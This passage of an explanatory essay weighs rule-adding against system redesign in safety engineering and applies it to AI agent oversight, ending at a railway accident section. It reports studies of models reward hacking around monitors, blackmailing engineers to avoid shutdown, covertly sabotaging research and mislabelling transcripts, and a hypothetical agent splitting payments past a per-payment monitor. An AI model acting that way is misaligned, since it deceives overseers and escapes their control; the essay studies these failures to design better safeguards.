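| Invalid | Incorrect, obsolete | New staff receive training for tasks that the job no longer includes |

A firm can fix most of this, for example by shortening a form, moving a meeting or making a file searchable. It has to remove only the invalid features.

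Workers and supervisors blamed accidents for part of the growth in safety clutter. One field leader complained that after an accident managers add something new and never ask why the existing procedures failed. Another participant said that everyone has to retake training. Raheemy and colleagues write that "today's clutter was often yesterday's safety solution". The clutter wastes considerable time. One crew began its first meeting at 6:25 and, two meetings later, started work at 9:25.

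None of this shows that clutter causes injuries, and Raheemy and colleagues don't claim that it does. They measured no safety outcomes, chose sites for variety and relied on workers' opinions of what was useful. Workers may well call a precaution useless because they have never seen it protect them, and they would sometimes be wrong. The study better supports the narrower claim that safety tasks compete for time, because a supervisor filling in forms is not on site checking on the crew.

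### When rules collide

Each new rule might conflict with any of the earlier ones. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 rules form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 200 form 19,900. The 101st rule alone adds 100 pairs, and nobody is likely to check them all.

Most pairs of rules never conflict, because a conflict requires a task that triggers both rules and leaves no action that satisfies both. A rule about deleting files, for example, will rarely conflict with a rule about the tone of emails. Suppose that each of 100 rules applies to 1% of tasks, independently of the others. Any given pair then applies to one task in 10,000, and a task triggers an average of about 0.5 pairs. If the two rules conflict in 1% of the cases where a pair applies, the agent faces a conflict in about one task in 200. Doubling the number of rules to 200 makes conflicts about four times as common, though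 still rare, at about one task in 50.

Real rules are not independent, because developers add them after incidents and so they cluster around risky tasks. Suppose one rule forbids the agent to delete anything outside the named folder, and another, added after a privacy incident, forbids it to leave customer data in temporary files. If one of the agent's tools leaves a temporary file of customer data in the neighbouring folder, the agent has to break one rule or stop and ask. Engineers soon discover the common conflicts, and they can settle many at once by ranking the rules. The remaining conflicts tend to involve unusual combinations of events, when the agent and its overseers are already dealing with something unfamiliar.

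Even when rules don't contradict each other, together they can leave too few options. If ten rules apply to a situation, and each independently forbids a fifth of the possible responses, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) remain. The real loss is usually smaller because rules written after similar incidents forbid many of the same responses. But an unforeseen emergency may require one of the forbidden responses.

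### Does Safety-II make anything safer?

Resilience engineers have argued mostly from cases, and their critics ask for evidence of results. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, groups Safety-II with related movements as the "New View" and describes their main claims as untested. By Cooper's account, one review covered 472 publications on resilience engineering and reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Another review, of 46 works on safety management, found quantitative studies of its usefulness "entirely missing". Cooper proposes comparing injury rates over several years, before and after companies adopt the approach, in a sample of more than 30 and alongside similar companies that don't adopt it.

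Cooper also doubts the emphasis on what goes right, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that nobody can define what goes right without first defining what goes wrong. A high success rate can hide a lot of harm. If 99.9% of America's 125 million workers had been unharmed in 2019, as many as 125,000 could have died. The actual number of fatal injuries was 5,333.

Cooper even thinks the approach could be dangerous, citing a figure from Amalberti that the risk of a fatal event approaches 1 in 100 per exposure to the danger when individuals make their own decisions without rules or constraints. Deep-sea fishing, where skippers often decide alone whether to carry on in bad conditions, has about half the rate of fatal incidents when formal safety structures are in place. These are good reasons to have rules, but weaker evidence on whether an organisation that already has hundreds should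 add another. Cooper's concern has some basis, since Dekker has called for "Safety Anarchists" who push back against petty rules. But Provan and colleagues, including Dekker, want to guide adaptation rather than leave everyone to decide for themselves.

The best reply to Cooper is to concede that the evidence is missing and point out that conventional safety management has a similar gap. Provan and colleagues report "no compelling empirical evidence" that safety professionals, most of whom practise centralised control, improve their organisations' safety. Raheemy and colleagues note that most safety practices have never been rigorously evaluated. Cooper can point to decades of research on Safety-I methods, though he grants that some of it leaves much to be desired. The reply doesn't show that guided adaptability works, but it does undermine the assumption that another approval step must be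 the cautious choice when evidence is lacking.

Trials in which an organisation removes clutter would be more informative. Logan Water, a utility in Queensland, began one in 2018 with its contractor Downer and researchers from Griffith University, where Rae, Provan and Dekker developed the idea of clutter. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports estimated savings of 20% on site supervision and 5% on the total cost of routine renewal work, and clearer communication about safety. The partners decided to abandon their hazard cards but kept permits. They also kept the traditional system for new or complex projects and reserved the slimmest version for routine work with contractors they trusted. The account comes from the project itself and includes no injury figures, so it is stronger evidence that clutter wastes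 money than that removing it is safe.

The construction studies of 2025 and 2026 don't settle the matter either, because they identify clutter without removing any. Lim and colleagues say the consequences of removing it are untested. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety* sets out the 2026 research group's plan for field experiments to measure them.

Cooper and the people he criticises largely agree about rule books. He cites research on coal mining in which a few good procedures worked much better than many bloated ones, and says he has promoted this kind of simplification since the 1990s. A developer can therefore reject Safety-II as unproven and still have good reason to keep its rules few and clear.

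## The case for redesigning the system instead of adding rules

Even a short, clear rule book works only if people and models follow it. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), would rather design a system so that it cannot easily reach a dangerous state, and use rules only for what the design can't cover. She calls this approach Safety-III. Stakeholders first decide which losses are unacceptable. Engineers then identify the system states that can lead to those losses, called hazards, and build in limits that prevent them.

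### Was Safety-I ever normal practice?

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-I, the approach Hollnagel contrasts with Safety-II, a straw man. She had worked in safety engineering for 40 years and helped write the reports on the Columbia space shuttle and Deepwater Horizon disasters, and she did not recognise Safety-I as anything engineers did. She says that for at least 70 years engineers have looked for hazards before anyone gets hurt, and that Hollnagel confuses their work with workplace safety, where employers often did blame workers and demand compliance. Her later paper on health care, *Safety-III*, adds that hospitals don't wait for an outbreak before they sterilise instruments. She considers accident investigation useful but a small part of the job, and thinks finding one cause at a time is extremely inefficient.

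She has some independent support. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that Hollnagel coined the label "Safety-I" and that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses it, so the debate has only one party. But a developer that responds to every deletion with another block rule is practising find and fix, whatever it calls the process.

Leveson is less convincing when she treats Safety-I as a purely reactive method. Hollnagel and colleagues write that it can start from a recognised risk as well as an accident, and that it includes finding hazards to eliminate or contain them. Much of what Leveson describes as ordinary engineering would fit that description. Both sides also reject the idea that engineers can understand a complex system by studying its parts separately.

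Her objection to Safety-II is more practical. She calls it "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes money and attention from methods that work. She argues that studying success reveals little about where danger begins. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose. Skilled people also can't adapt if the design leaves them no means to. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and highly trained operators lost their instruments and the power they needed to respond.

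However, Hollnagel sees the two approaches as complementary. Leveson finds it exasperating that he criticises existing methods for 200 pages and then recommends them. Her warning therefore applies to organisations that replace existing methods with Safety-II, which its founders did not propose.

### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's model of accidents treats safety as a matter of control, and her simplest example is a thermostat. The thermostat enforces a limit by keeping a room within a certain temperature range, but the temperature can vary freely within that range. A sensor provides feedback by measuring the current temperature, and the thermostat uses this to update its model of the room, which Leveson calls a process model. If the process model shows that the room is too cold, the thermostat takes a control action and switches on the heating. The sensor then registers the warmer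 temperature, and the loop repeats.

The controller can also be a pilot or a manager, whose process model is a mental one. An accident happens when the loop fails to enforce the limit, often because the controller's process model no longer matches reality. Leveson gives the example of spacecraft software that registers a landing too early and switches off the engines during the descent. Switching them off would be correct on the ground, and the accident can happen without any part breaking.

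In an oversight pipeline, a monitor controls an agent, engineers control the monitor through its instructions, and managers control the engineers through budgets and priorities. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include incentives and workplace culture as well as strict commands.

Leaders can also misjudge how safe a system is. In Leveson's analysis of the Columbia disaster, NASA engineers kept finding and fixing problems, which encouraged the belief that the most important ones were gone. That belief, along with budget cuts and pressure to launch, led NASA to reduce its safety work. Fixes can therefore weaken oversight even if each one works. Feedback can also become misleading. When some industries rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents, people hid the minor ones, and serious accidents increased.

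An investigator using this model asks why the controls at every level did not prevent the loss. Leveson describes a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a necessary drug before surgery. A conventional investigation would probably have stopped at the nurse's omission. But the type of surgery was new to the hospital, and in similar operations the nurse had never needed to give the drug. Nobody told her this one was different, the usual conversation between doctor and nurse didn't cover it, and the electronic record did not specify who was responsible. Everyone thought somebody else was giving the drug. Reprimanding the nurse would have left these conditions in place. Nobody investigated in this way until the third occurrence.

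Once investigators know how a hazard arises, Leveson wants designers to eliminate it if they can, make it rarer if they can't, and limit the harm as a last resort. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line. Connectors that don't fit the wrong line make this mistake impossible, a policy on how to connect tubes makes it rarer, and detecting a wrong connection may let staff reverse it in time. Hospitals might choose the policy because the special connectors cost more than universal ones.

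### The agent that spent $16,000

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a budget of $5,000 a month for online services. A monitor reads each payment request and blocks any above $500. The agent needs a lot of computing time, which a vendor sells in $400 blocks. In one week the agent buys 40 blocks and spends $16,000. The monitor works as designed and approves every payment, because each one is below $500.

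| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Payment monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to enforce | Room stays within a range of temperatures | Agent spends at most $5,000 a month |
| Feedback | Current temperature | Size of the payment requested |
| Process model | Room is too cold, too warm or about right | Payment is large or small |
| Control action | Switch the heating on or off | Allow or block the payment |

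The limit applies to a total, but the feedback contains only individual payments, so a more intelligent monitor reading the same requests would do no better.

The company could ban the vendor, which takes ten minutes, but the agent would find another vendor that sells in small blocks, and the company would ban that one too. The company could also lower the threshold to $100, but the agent could still spend $16,000 in 160 payments, and the monitor would block many legitimate purchases. A second monitor that read the same requests would miss the same thing. Haavik cites the Challenger disaster, in which the space shuttle had a backup for the rubber seal that failed, but both seals depended on the weather and both failed in the same launch.

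A structural fix enforces the monthly limit in the payment system. The system records how much has been spent so far this month and accepts a payment only if it keeps the total at or below $5,000. It accepts twelve of the $400 blocks, for $4,800, and refuses the thirteenth. It has to check and record each payment in a single step. Otherwise two copies of the agent could each see that $4,600 had been spent, each request $300, and together bring the total to $5,200.

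The $5,000 monthly limit covers every way of overspending through the payment system. To set it, the company only had to know that overspending was a hazard. It didn't have to foresee the vendor, the small blocks or the agent's reasons. The company can delete its list of banned vendors, but it should probably keep the check on single payments, because a fraudulent invoice for $3,000 would fit within the monthly total. The limit also doesn't stop the agent from wasting the whole $5,000 or overspending on a second card outside the system.

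The limit will sometimes block a payment the company needs, such as renewing an important service at the end of an expensive month. Leveson says people can handle such surprises only if they find out in time and have a way to intervene. The payment system could therefore warn an employee when spending reaches $4,000 and let that person, but not the agent, raise the limit. Her approach here is close to Safety-II, except that she starts with the equipment people need to adapt.

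### How different is this from older ideas?

Leveson presents her model as a break with older theories of accidents, including the "Swiss cheese" model of the psychologist James Reason. Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them, and said an accident happens when the holes line up. Leveson has called this a reinvention of a theory by H. W. Heinrich, who in 1931 compared accidents to a row of falling dominoes.

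Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay for a volume in Reason's honour, replies that Leveson has misread Reason's model. A falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas when one of Reason's barriers fails, the next will normally hold. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Hopkins also denies that Reason looked for a single root cause, overemphasised human error or ignored flaws that lie dormant for years, and points out that Reason's fuller diagram traces errors back to decisions by the organisation. Hopkins considers Leveson's approach "very similar" to Reason's and accuses her of attacking a straw man, the same accusation she made against Hollnagel.

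Hopkins has the stronger argument on the points he lists. An investigator using Reason's model could well have noticed that the payment monitor never received totals. Leveson's model has the modest advantage of making this harder to miss, because it requires the investigator to write down what information each controller had.

Hopkins also defends learning from accidents against Dekker, who questions the value of looking back because the past doesn't fully determine the future. Hopkins answers that prevention doesn't require prediction. It's enough to find a change that would have prevented the accident and that somebody can make, so that similar accidents become less likely. He thinks hindsight is unfair when used to assign blame but helpful when used for prevention.

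This is a good defence of investigating incidents, but it doesn't settle which fix to choose. Banning the vendor was within the company's power and would also have prevented the $16,000 bill. Leveson's preference for eliminating hazards provides a way to choose, and it counts against the ban, which removes only one way to overspend.

### When redesign is a poor choice

Redesign takes time. If the new payment system needs three months of work, the company needs a temporary safeguard, perhaps having a person approve every purchase. That step is likely to stay after the new system arrives unless someone plans to remove it.

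Some redesigns aren't worth the cost. Suppose a redesign costs $60,000 and prevents overruns of $11,000 each. It pays for itself in less than half a year if overruns happen monthly, but takes more than five years if they happen yearly. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, finds that the literature on all three approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree, and argues that risk analysis would help people decide whether an approach suits their case. Leveson puts little emphasis on probabilities and calls their accuracy for complex systems controversial. The company can easily follow Aven's advice here because it can count its overruns. This is much harder for disasters that have never happened, where an unnecessary redesign, or a missing one, could do the most harm.

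The method also works only if someone has identified the hazard. If nobody at the company had thought of overspending as a danger, there would have been no limit to enforce. Leveson concedes that designing for unforeseen events may not be possible in all cases. Still, there are usually fewer hazards than ways to cause them, so a list of hazards is easier to complete than a list of everything an agent might do wrong.

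A built-in limit can also be more rigid than a rule. A person can disregard a rule that makes no sense in the circumstances, but an automatic limit applies even when its information is wrong. Leveson mentions an Airbus A320 whose computers still registered it as airborne after it landed in Warsaw, which prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust to slow down. Locked cockpit doors keep attackers out, but on a Germanwings flight one kept the captain out while the co-pilot flew the plane into a mountain. Leveson still supports locked doors because she thinks attackers are the more likely danger. Where errors in both directions are plausible, she suggests a softer limit, such as prescription software that asks a doctor to confirm an unusual dose instead of refusing it.

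Finally, a new control can also fail. In 2024 a faulty update to a widely used security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. Similarly, an outage in the new payment system would stop every purchase the agent makes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are normal in complex, tightly linked systems, and safety researchers have disagreed ever since about whether extra controls help or just add complexity.

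In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) side with Leveson. They summarize her reply as saying that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model, while a redesign that eliminates a hazard can reduce both risk and complexity. The tube connectors are a good example of such a redesign, because they make some checks unnecessary. The payment limit is a weaker example, because it adds a component that someone has to update whenever the company opens another account.

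### What AI developers have and haven't adopted

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers mostly try to improve individual components, by training the model to behave, testing it on benchmarks and adding filters or other models to check its output. This work is necessary, but components that each meet their specification can still cause harm in combination, as the agent and the monitor did in the payment example. They also criticise developers for relying on a "human in the loop" who may have neither the information nor the control to prevent an accident, and who then takes the blame for it. After an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, though the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. Approval prompts can put users of AI agents in a similar position.

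The technology industry has adopted one practice that comes closer to Leveson's idea of control. Site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running, gives each service an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. A service that may be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month has a budget of about 43 minutes. Once it has used them up, the company delays new features. According to Kroll and colleagues, this works because managers commit to the threshold in advance and deliberately make it hard to override. They warn that it may not transfer easily to safety. A company has commercial reasons to keep a service running, but it may need outside pressure, such as regulation, where safety conflicts with its interests.

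Some researchers have applied Leveson's accident model to AI systems. Kroll and colleagues leave open how well it works there, partly because an AI model learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers have no complete specification to analyse. They also worry that the more detailed an analysis is, the more readily people will treat passing it as proof of safety.

Their evidence comes mainly from disasters, including Chernobyl, Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These cases involved rushed work and suppressed bad news, but a study of disasters can't show how often organisations with the same faults avoid one. Their account is also somewhat unfair to AI developers, who do use structural limits. A sandbox restricts an agent whatever the agent decides, and OpenAI's fixes in 2026 included redesigns as well as new monitors. The criticism applies best to safeguards such as the automated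 check in Claude Code, where one model judges another's actions. A payment system can enforce a spending limit by adding up dollars, but nobody has found an equally simple quantity to limit for many of the things people ask agents to do.

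## The case that AI systems change faster than the fixes

Railway engineers can put a signal where two trains collided and expect it to work on later trains, because a train doesn't look for a way around a signal. An AI agent that pursues a goal may find the next option that a new rule doesn't forbid, as the agent in the spending example would if the company banned its vendor. Developers also replace their models often, so the model whose failure prompted a rule may be out of use before the next incident.

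An existing model can find another way to reach a result its developer wanted to prevent. A separate problem is that a new model can fail in ways earlier models could not.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, described how a system can get around a fix in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the online reference site Arbital. Suppose a system ranks its options by how well they serve a goal, and its programmers add a penalty to rule out the top option, X. The new top option may then be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty.

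Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers penalise heroin. It turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. After several more rounds it goes back to taking out the rubbish and seems safe, but the penalties cover only the options it has been able to consider so far, and it is still becoming more capable.

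The argument has three premises. First, the system must search for options by their results, so that whatever made a forbidden option attractive also makes similar options attractive. Second, there must be too many similar options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, programmers can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose, but they can't check every chemical that acts like heroin. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programmers have one, because the rules define what counts as a win.

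A fix should therefore hold where one of the premises fails. The monthly spending limit holds because it is checked against an exact total. The rule "Delete nothing that a colleague might need" has no such total, and an agent tidying a shared drive has many options.

Yudkowsky notes that people behave similarly when a government outlaws a profitable practice, often moving to one that barely complies. A ban can still reduce a harm without ending it, which suggests a limit to the argument.

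In a comment below the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of this but doubted it was a separate problem. He thought any design that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions was doomed for many reasons, and that sensible people wouldn't build one. Yudkowsky expected that advanced systems would end up searching a rich space of options for the best one, whatever their designers intended.

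Modern training gives Yudkowsky's first premise some support, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted. The model could cheat in three known ways, and their monitor detected only one. When they penalised the cheating it detected, that kind stopped, but another kind rose from 1.6% of attempts to about 26%. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The penalty did reduce cheating overall, since the model had cheated on most attempts without it, but a developer relying on that monitor would not have seen any of the cheating that remained.

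Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives two reasons why a problem may return after every simple fix. First, some behaviour, such as staying in operation, helps with almost any goal, so blocking one form of it leaves the reason for it in place. Second, human values are complicated, so the option that best satisfies a short description of them will probably be one that people don't want. Yudkowsky concludes that anything developers had to patch until it worked will probably break when the system becomes much more capable.

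His own historical example is more hopeful. Early AI programmers tried to write logical rules for cases such as a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and had to keep adding exceptions. Causal models later handled such cases compactly because they represent what causes what. A long series of patches may therefore mean that engineers are missing a better design, which is close to Leveson's view.

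### When new faults keep arriving

Each new ability makes new failures possible, and safety training that worked before may not cover them. For example, a model can't delete a folder until it has tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat, which had been enough while people mainly used models for chatting. But in fictional tests where the model used tools and faced being shut down, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer. The researchers attribute most of this behavior to safety training that didn't adequately cover tool use.

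Anthropic has since made substantial progress on those tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues searched for other failures in models from six companies and found four: covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later results, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In one simulated research project, one model secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs and another in one of 20, while ten others never did so in 200 runs combined. The researchers tested only recent models and deliberately looked for failures, so some of these may be old ones that nobody had tested for, though they still add to the developer's list of problems to fix.

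The basic reliability-growth model, which counts down a fixed stock of faults, leaves such additions out. Suppose instead that new faults arrive at an average rate of a per day, that each fault causes one failure before engineers fix it, and that each fix creates another fault with probability p. If there are F failures a day, engineers make F fixes a day, and those fixes create pF new faults. In the long run, engineers remove faults as fast as new ones appear:

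F = a + pF, so F = a/(1 − p)

With a = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the rate settles at 0.125 failures a day, or one every eight days, no matter how diligently the engineers fix what they find. The table uses the earlier example of a program with 50 faults, each causing 0.01 failures a day, with p = 0.2 in both columns.

| Day | Failures per day if no new faults arrive | Failures per day if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
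| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.225 | 0.293 |
| 200 | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| 365 | 0.027 | 0.145 |
| 730 | 0.001 | 0.126 |

In the first few months, both programs improve quickly, and a developer could easily mistake one for the other. After two years, one has almost no failures, while the other's failure rate has levelled off.

If every fix is a rule and nobody removes any, the number of rules grows by about 46 a year for as long as new faults arrive.

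The outlook is better when failures are measured per session. At 10,000 sessions a day, 0.125 failures a day is 12.5 per million sessions. If *a* stays the same while use grows to 40,000 sessions a day, the rate falls to about three per million. So failures per session can converge even though failures never stop. But growth in use tends to bring new kinds of tasks, which would raise *a*, and more people will encounter each fault before engineers can fix it.

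### What would lower the arrival rate

Repair speed still matters. If each fault causes three failures before anyone fixes it, the long-run failure rate triples to 0.375 a day. But even instant repair can't bring the rate below 0.125, because engineers learn of each fault from a failure. To lower it further, they have to prevent faults or find them before users do. If tests catch 60% of all new faults before they cause failures, including faults that fixes create, the rate falls to 0.05 a day.

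A developer could also release models less often. If a new model comes out every 100 days and brings ten new faults, a is 0.1 faults per day. Releasing one every 200 days would halve a, unless the larger jump in ability brought more faults with each model.

Better training tasks would help too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models on identical tasks and links reinforcement learning to substantially more reward hacking. If flawed rewards teach models to cheat, fixing the rewards should prevent some faults in every later model trained on them.

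Removing access, for example by confining an agent to one folder, leaves the model's faults in place but stops many of them from causing failures, including faults that a new model brings. Arbital likewise recommends that an AI work within a list of approved strategies rather than do anything its programmers haven't forbidden. But people want more capable models for broader tasks, and broader tasks usually require more access. A developer that keeps granting exceptions will gradually restore the access it removed.

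### Does training against one failure prevent others?

Training could lower *a* if lessons from one failure carried over to failures nobody had seen. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

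Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice worked just as well with far less data, 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Training close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of other situations, and it made the test less useful, because a model could pass and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on situations like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A developer that trains on tests based on past incidents therefore needs other tests to check whether the training worked.

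Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two open models on documents about a set of principles and the reasons for them, then on simple conversations that followed those principles. In tests where an agent could cause harm to avoid being replaced, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. The training conversations didn't resemble these tests. When the models trained on conversations with written reasoning but no documents, the rates were 48% and 14%. With much more conversation data, however, one of the models did about as well without the documents.

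Li and colleagues also expanded a set of five rules in two ways. One version explained the reasons for the rules, and the other, equally long, added detailed subrules. Both generalised better than the bare rules. But in one of the models, cases of misreading a rule to justify harm fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and only to 12% with subrules. These results suggest that adding detail after each incident can help, but that explaining a rule's purpose in the same number of words may help more.

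OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. The models differed on questions close to the documents, but showed no consistent difference in more realistic chats and none on average when they worked as agents. This may be because OpenAI's documents were stories about AI, while those of Li and colleagues explained principles, though Kutasov and colleagues did get some benefit from stories. OpenAI also followed the documents with training in mathematics and coding but no safety training, so its models were never trained directly in the behaviour the documents described.

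OpenAI had better results when it rewarded good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one with the same amount of training. Even when the added examples came only from health conversations, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking.

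The evidence that fixes carry over is strongest for new examples of a known failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For all ten, the best method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though each larger model needed its own training. When the agents optimised for one benchmark instead of three to five, the improvement did not generalise. The hidden benchmarks tested the same ten failures in other forms, so they don't test whether the training prevents other kinds of failure.

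In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did test other kinds of failure. They trained a detector to recognise answers that exploit flaws in the scoring, then used it to reduce the reward for such answers.

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
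| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Overlong answers | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Cheating on code | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

The detector trained on overlong answers reduced sycophancy 89% as much as a dedicated detector did. The one trained on sycophancy achieved only 31% of the possible reduction in cheating on code. Training a model to exploit coding tests also raised its rate of sycophancy, from 36% to 59%.

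Ward and colleagues got broader protection from a different design. They confined most of what the model learned from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters after training. Cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, including the kinds their monitor could not detect.

Other training fixes leave a fault that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and retrained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then gave almost no bad answers to standard questions. When the questions resembled the original coding data, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones from the start was much less effective. A model trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave almost no bad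 answers to standard questions, but gave them 22% of the time when the questions resembled the code.

A fix can even cause misbehaviour where there was little or none. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training four models on well-behaved examples increased misbehaviour in a related area. In one small model, misaligned answers about privacy reached 31%, while broad alignment tests showed no considerable change. These experiments don't give a value for p, because they measure how often a model misbehaves rather than how many fixes introduce a new fault. They do suggest that developers should test related areas as well as the failure that prompted the fix.

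## What railways show about accident rates and growing rule books

Railways are old enough to show what happens to an organisation that has been adding fixes for fifty years. No AI developer is that old, and experiments lasting a few weeks on a model can show only whether a single fix works. Railways also suit rules unusually well, because trains run on fixed tracks to a timetable. Heimplaetzer (2007) describes the traditional view of a railway as "clockwork" that stays safe as long as staff follow strict rules and rarely have to decide anything for themselves.

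### How the rule books grew

Railway companies wrote rules after mishaps even when horses pulled the wagons. *British Railway Rule Books* (Horne, 2008) describes byelaws from the 1790s. In 1795 the Monmouthshire Canal Company let wagons on its railways weigh up to 70 hundredweight, or 3.5 tons. Several rails broke, and by 1799 the company had cut the limit to 30 hundredweight. By 1830 it had raised the limit in steps back to 70, presumably because rails had become stronger.

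Companies added other rules only to support existing ones. A company that fines the owners of overweight wagons has to know who they are, so companies made owners mark their wagons. The Ashby company then banned fictitious names. The Monmouthshire company made it an offence for a driver to refuse to identify the owner, and later required owners to register every wagon at its head office.

Modern rule books grew for several reasons. *The Impact of Safety Rules Revisions on Safety Culture, Incident Rates* (2003), a summary from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, reports that managers often wrote a new rule after an injury. Compensation law encouraged this, because injured railway workers have to show that their employer was at fault. Some people argue that companies multiplied rules to limit their liability. Mergers in the 1980s and 1990s then combined hundreds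 of overlapping and sometimes conflicting rules.

Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) found surprisingly little literature on how companies should decide which rules they need or how to keep those rules appropriate.

### Fifty years of accidents in Norway

Norway has one of the best long records of accidents. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, used it to examine Amalberti's warning about systems that are already very safe. They covered the main lines from 1962 to 2011 and counted as accidents only events that at least damaged property and disrupted traffic for a few hours or more. They left out suicides. Then they fitted a trend:

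expected accidents in a year = α × k × e^(βt)

Here k is the distance trains ran that year, in millions of kilometres, and t is the number of years since the start. The constant α is the accident rate at the start, and the constant β is its yearly change. They estimated α at 4.9 per million train-kilometres and β at −0.035. The rate therefore fell by about 3.5% a year and halved roughly every 20 years. Over the whole period it fell by more than 80%.

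Their yearly figures give the following rates for five-year periods. Fatal train accidents are collisions, derailments and impacts with fixed objects in which somebody died.

| Period | Accidents per million train-km | Fatal train accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–66 | 4.27 | 4 |
| 1967–71 | 3.86 | 5 |
| 1972–76 | 2.92 | 5 |
| 1977–81 | 2.48 | 2 |
| 1982–86 | 2.21 | 0 |
| 1987–91 | 2.60 | 2 |
| 1992–96 | 1.51 | 3 |
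| 1997–2001 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 2002–06 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 2007–11 | 0.44 | 1 |

The rate was slightly higher in 1987–91 than ten years earlier. Collisions and derailments peaked in those years, and Elvik and Voll don't know why. The rate then fell by more than 80% in two decades, although someone looking at the figures in 1991 could reasonably have concluded that the railway had stopped getting safer. Trains did hit fixed objects more often towards the end, perhaps because wetter weather caused more landslides, but the long-term increase is not statistically significant.

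The simplest reliability growth model predicts a steady percentage fall, on average, if engineers keep removing equally troublesome faults from a fixed stock. A railway might also see such a fall if it steadily replaced old track, signals and trains, so the shape of the curve can't show which of these happened. The curve also doesn't show that the rate is heading for zero, because the formula doesn't include a floor.

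Fatal train accidents are too rare to measure recent progress in safety well, with only 23 in fifty years. Elvik and Voll put the expected number in 2011 at 0.17, or about one every six years. At that rate, a decade without any would happen by chance nearly one time in five. Their figures for passengers are even less stable. Passengers' risk of death was 0.46 per billion kilometres travelled in 1992–2011 but only 0.07 in 2002–2011. Almost all of the difference comes from one collision, at Åsta in January 2000, which killed 19 people.

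### Why a rise in incident reports is hard to interpret

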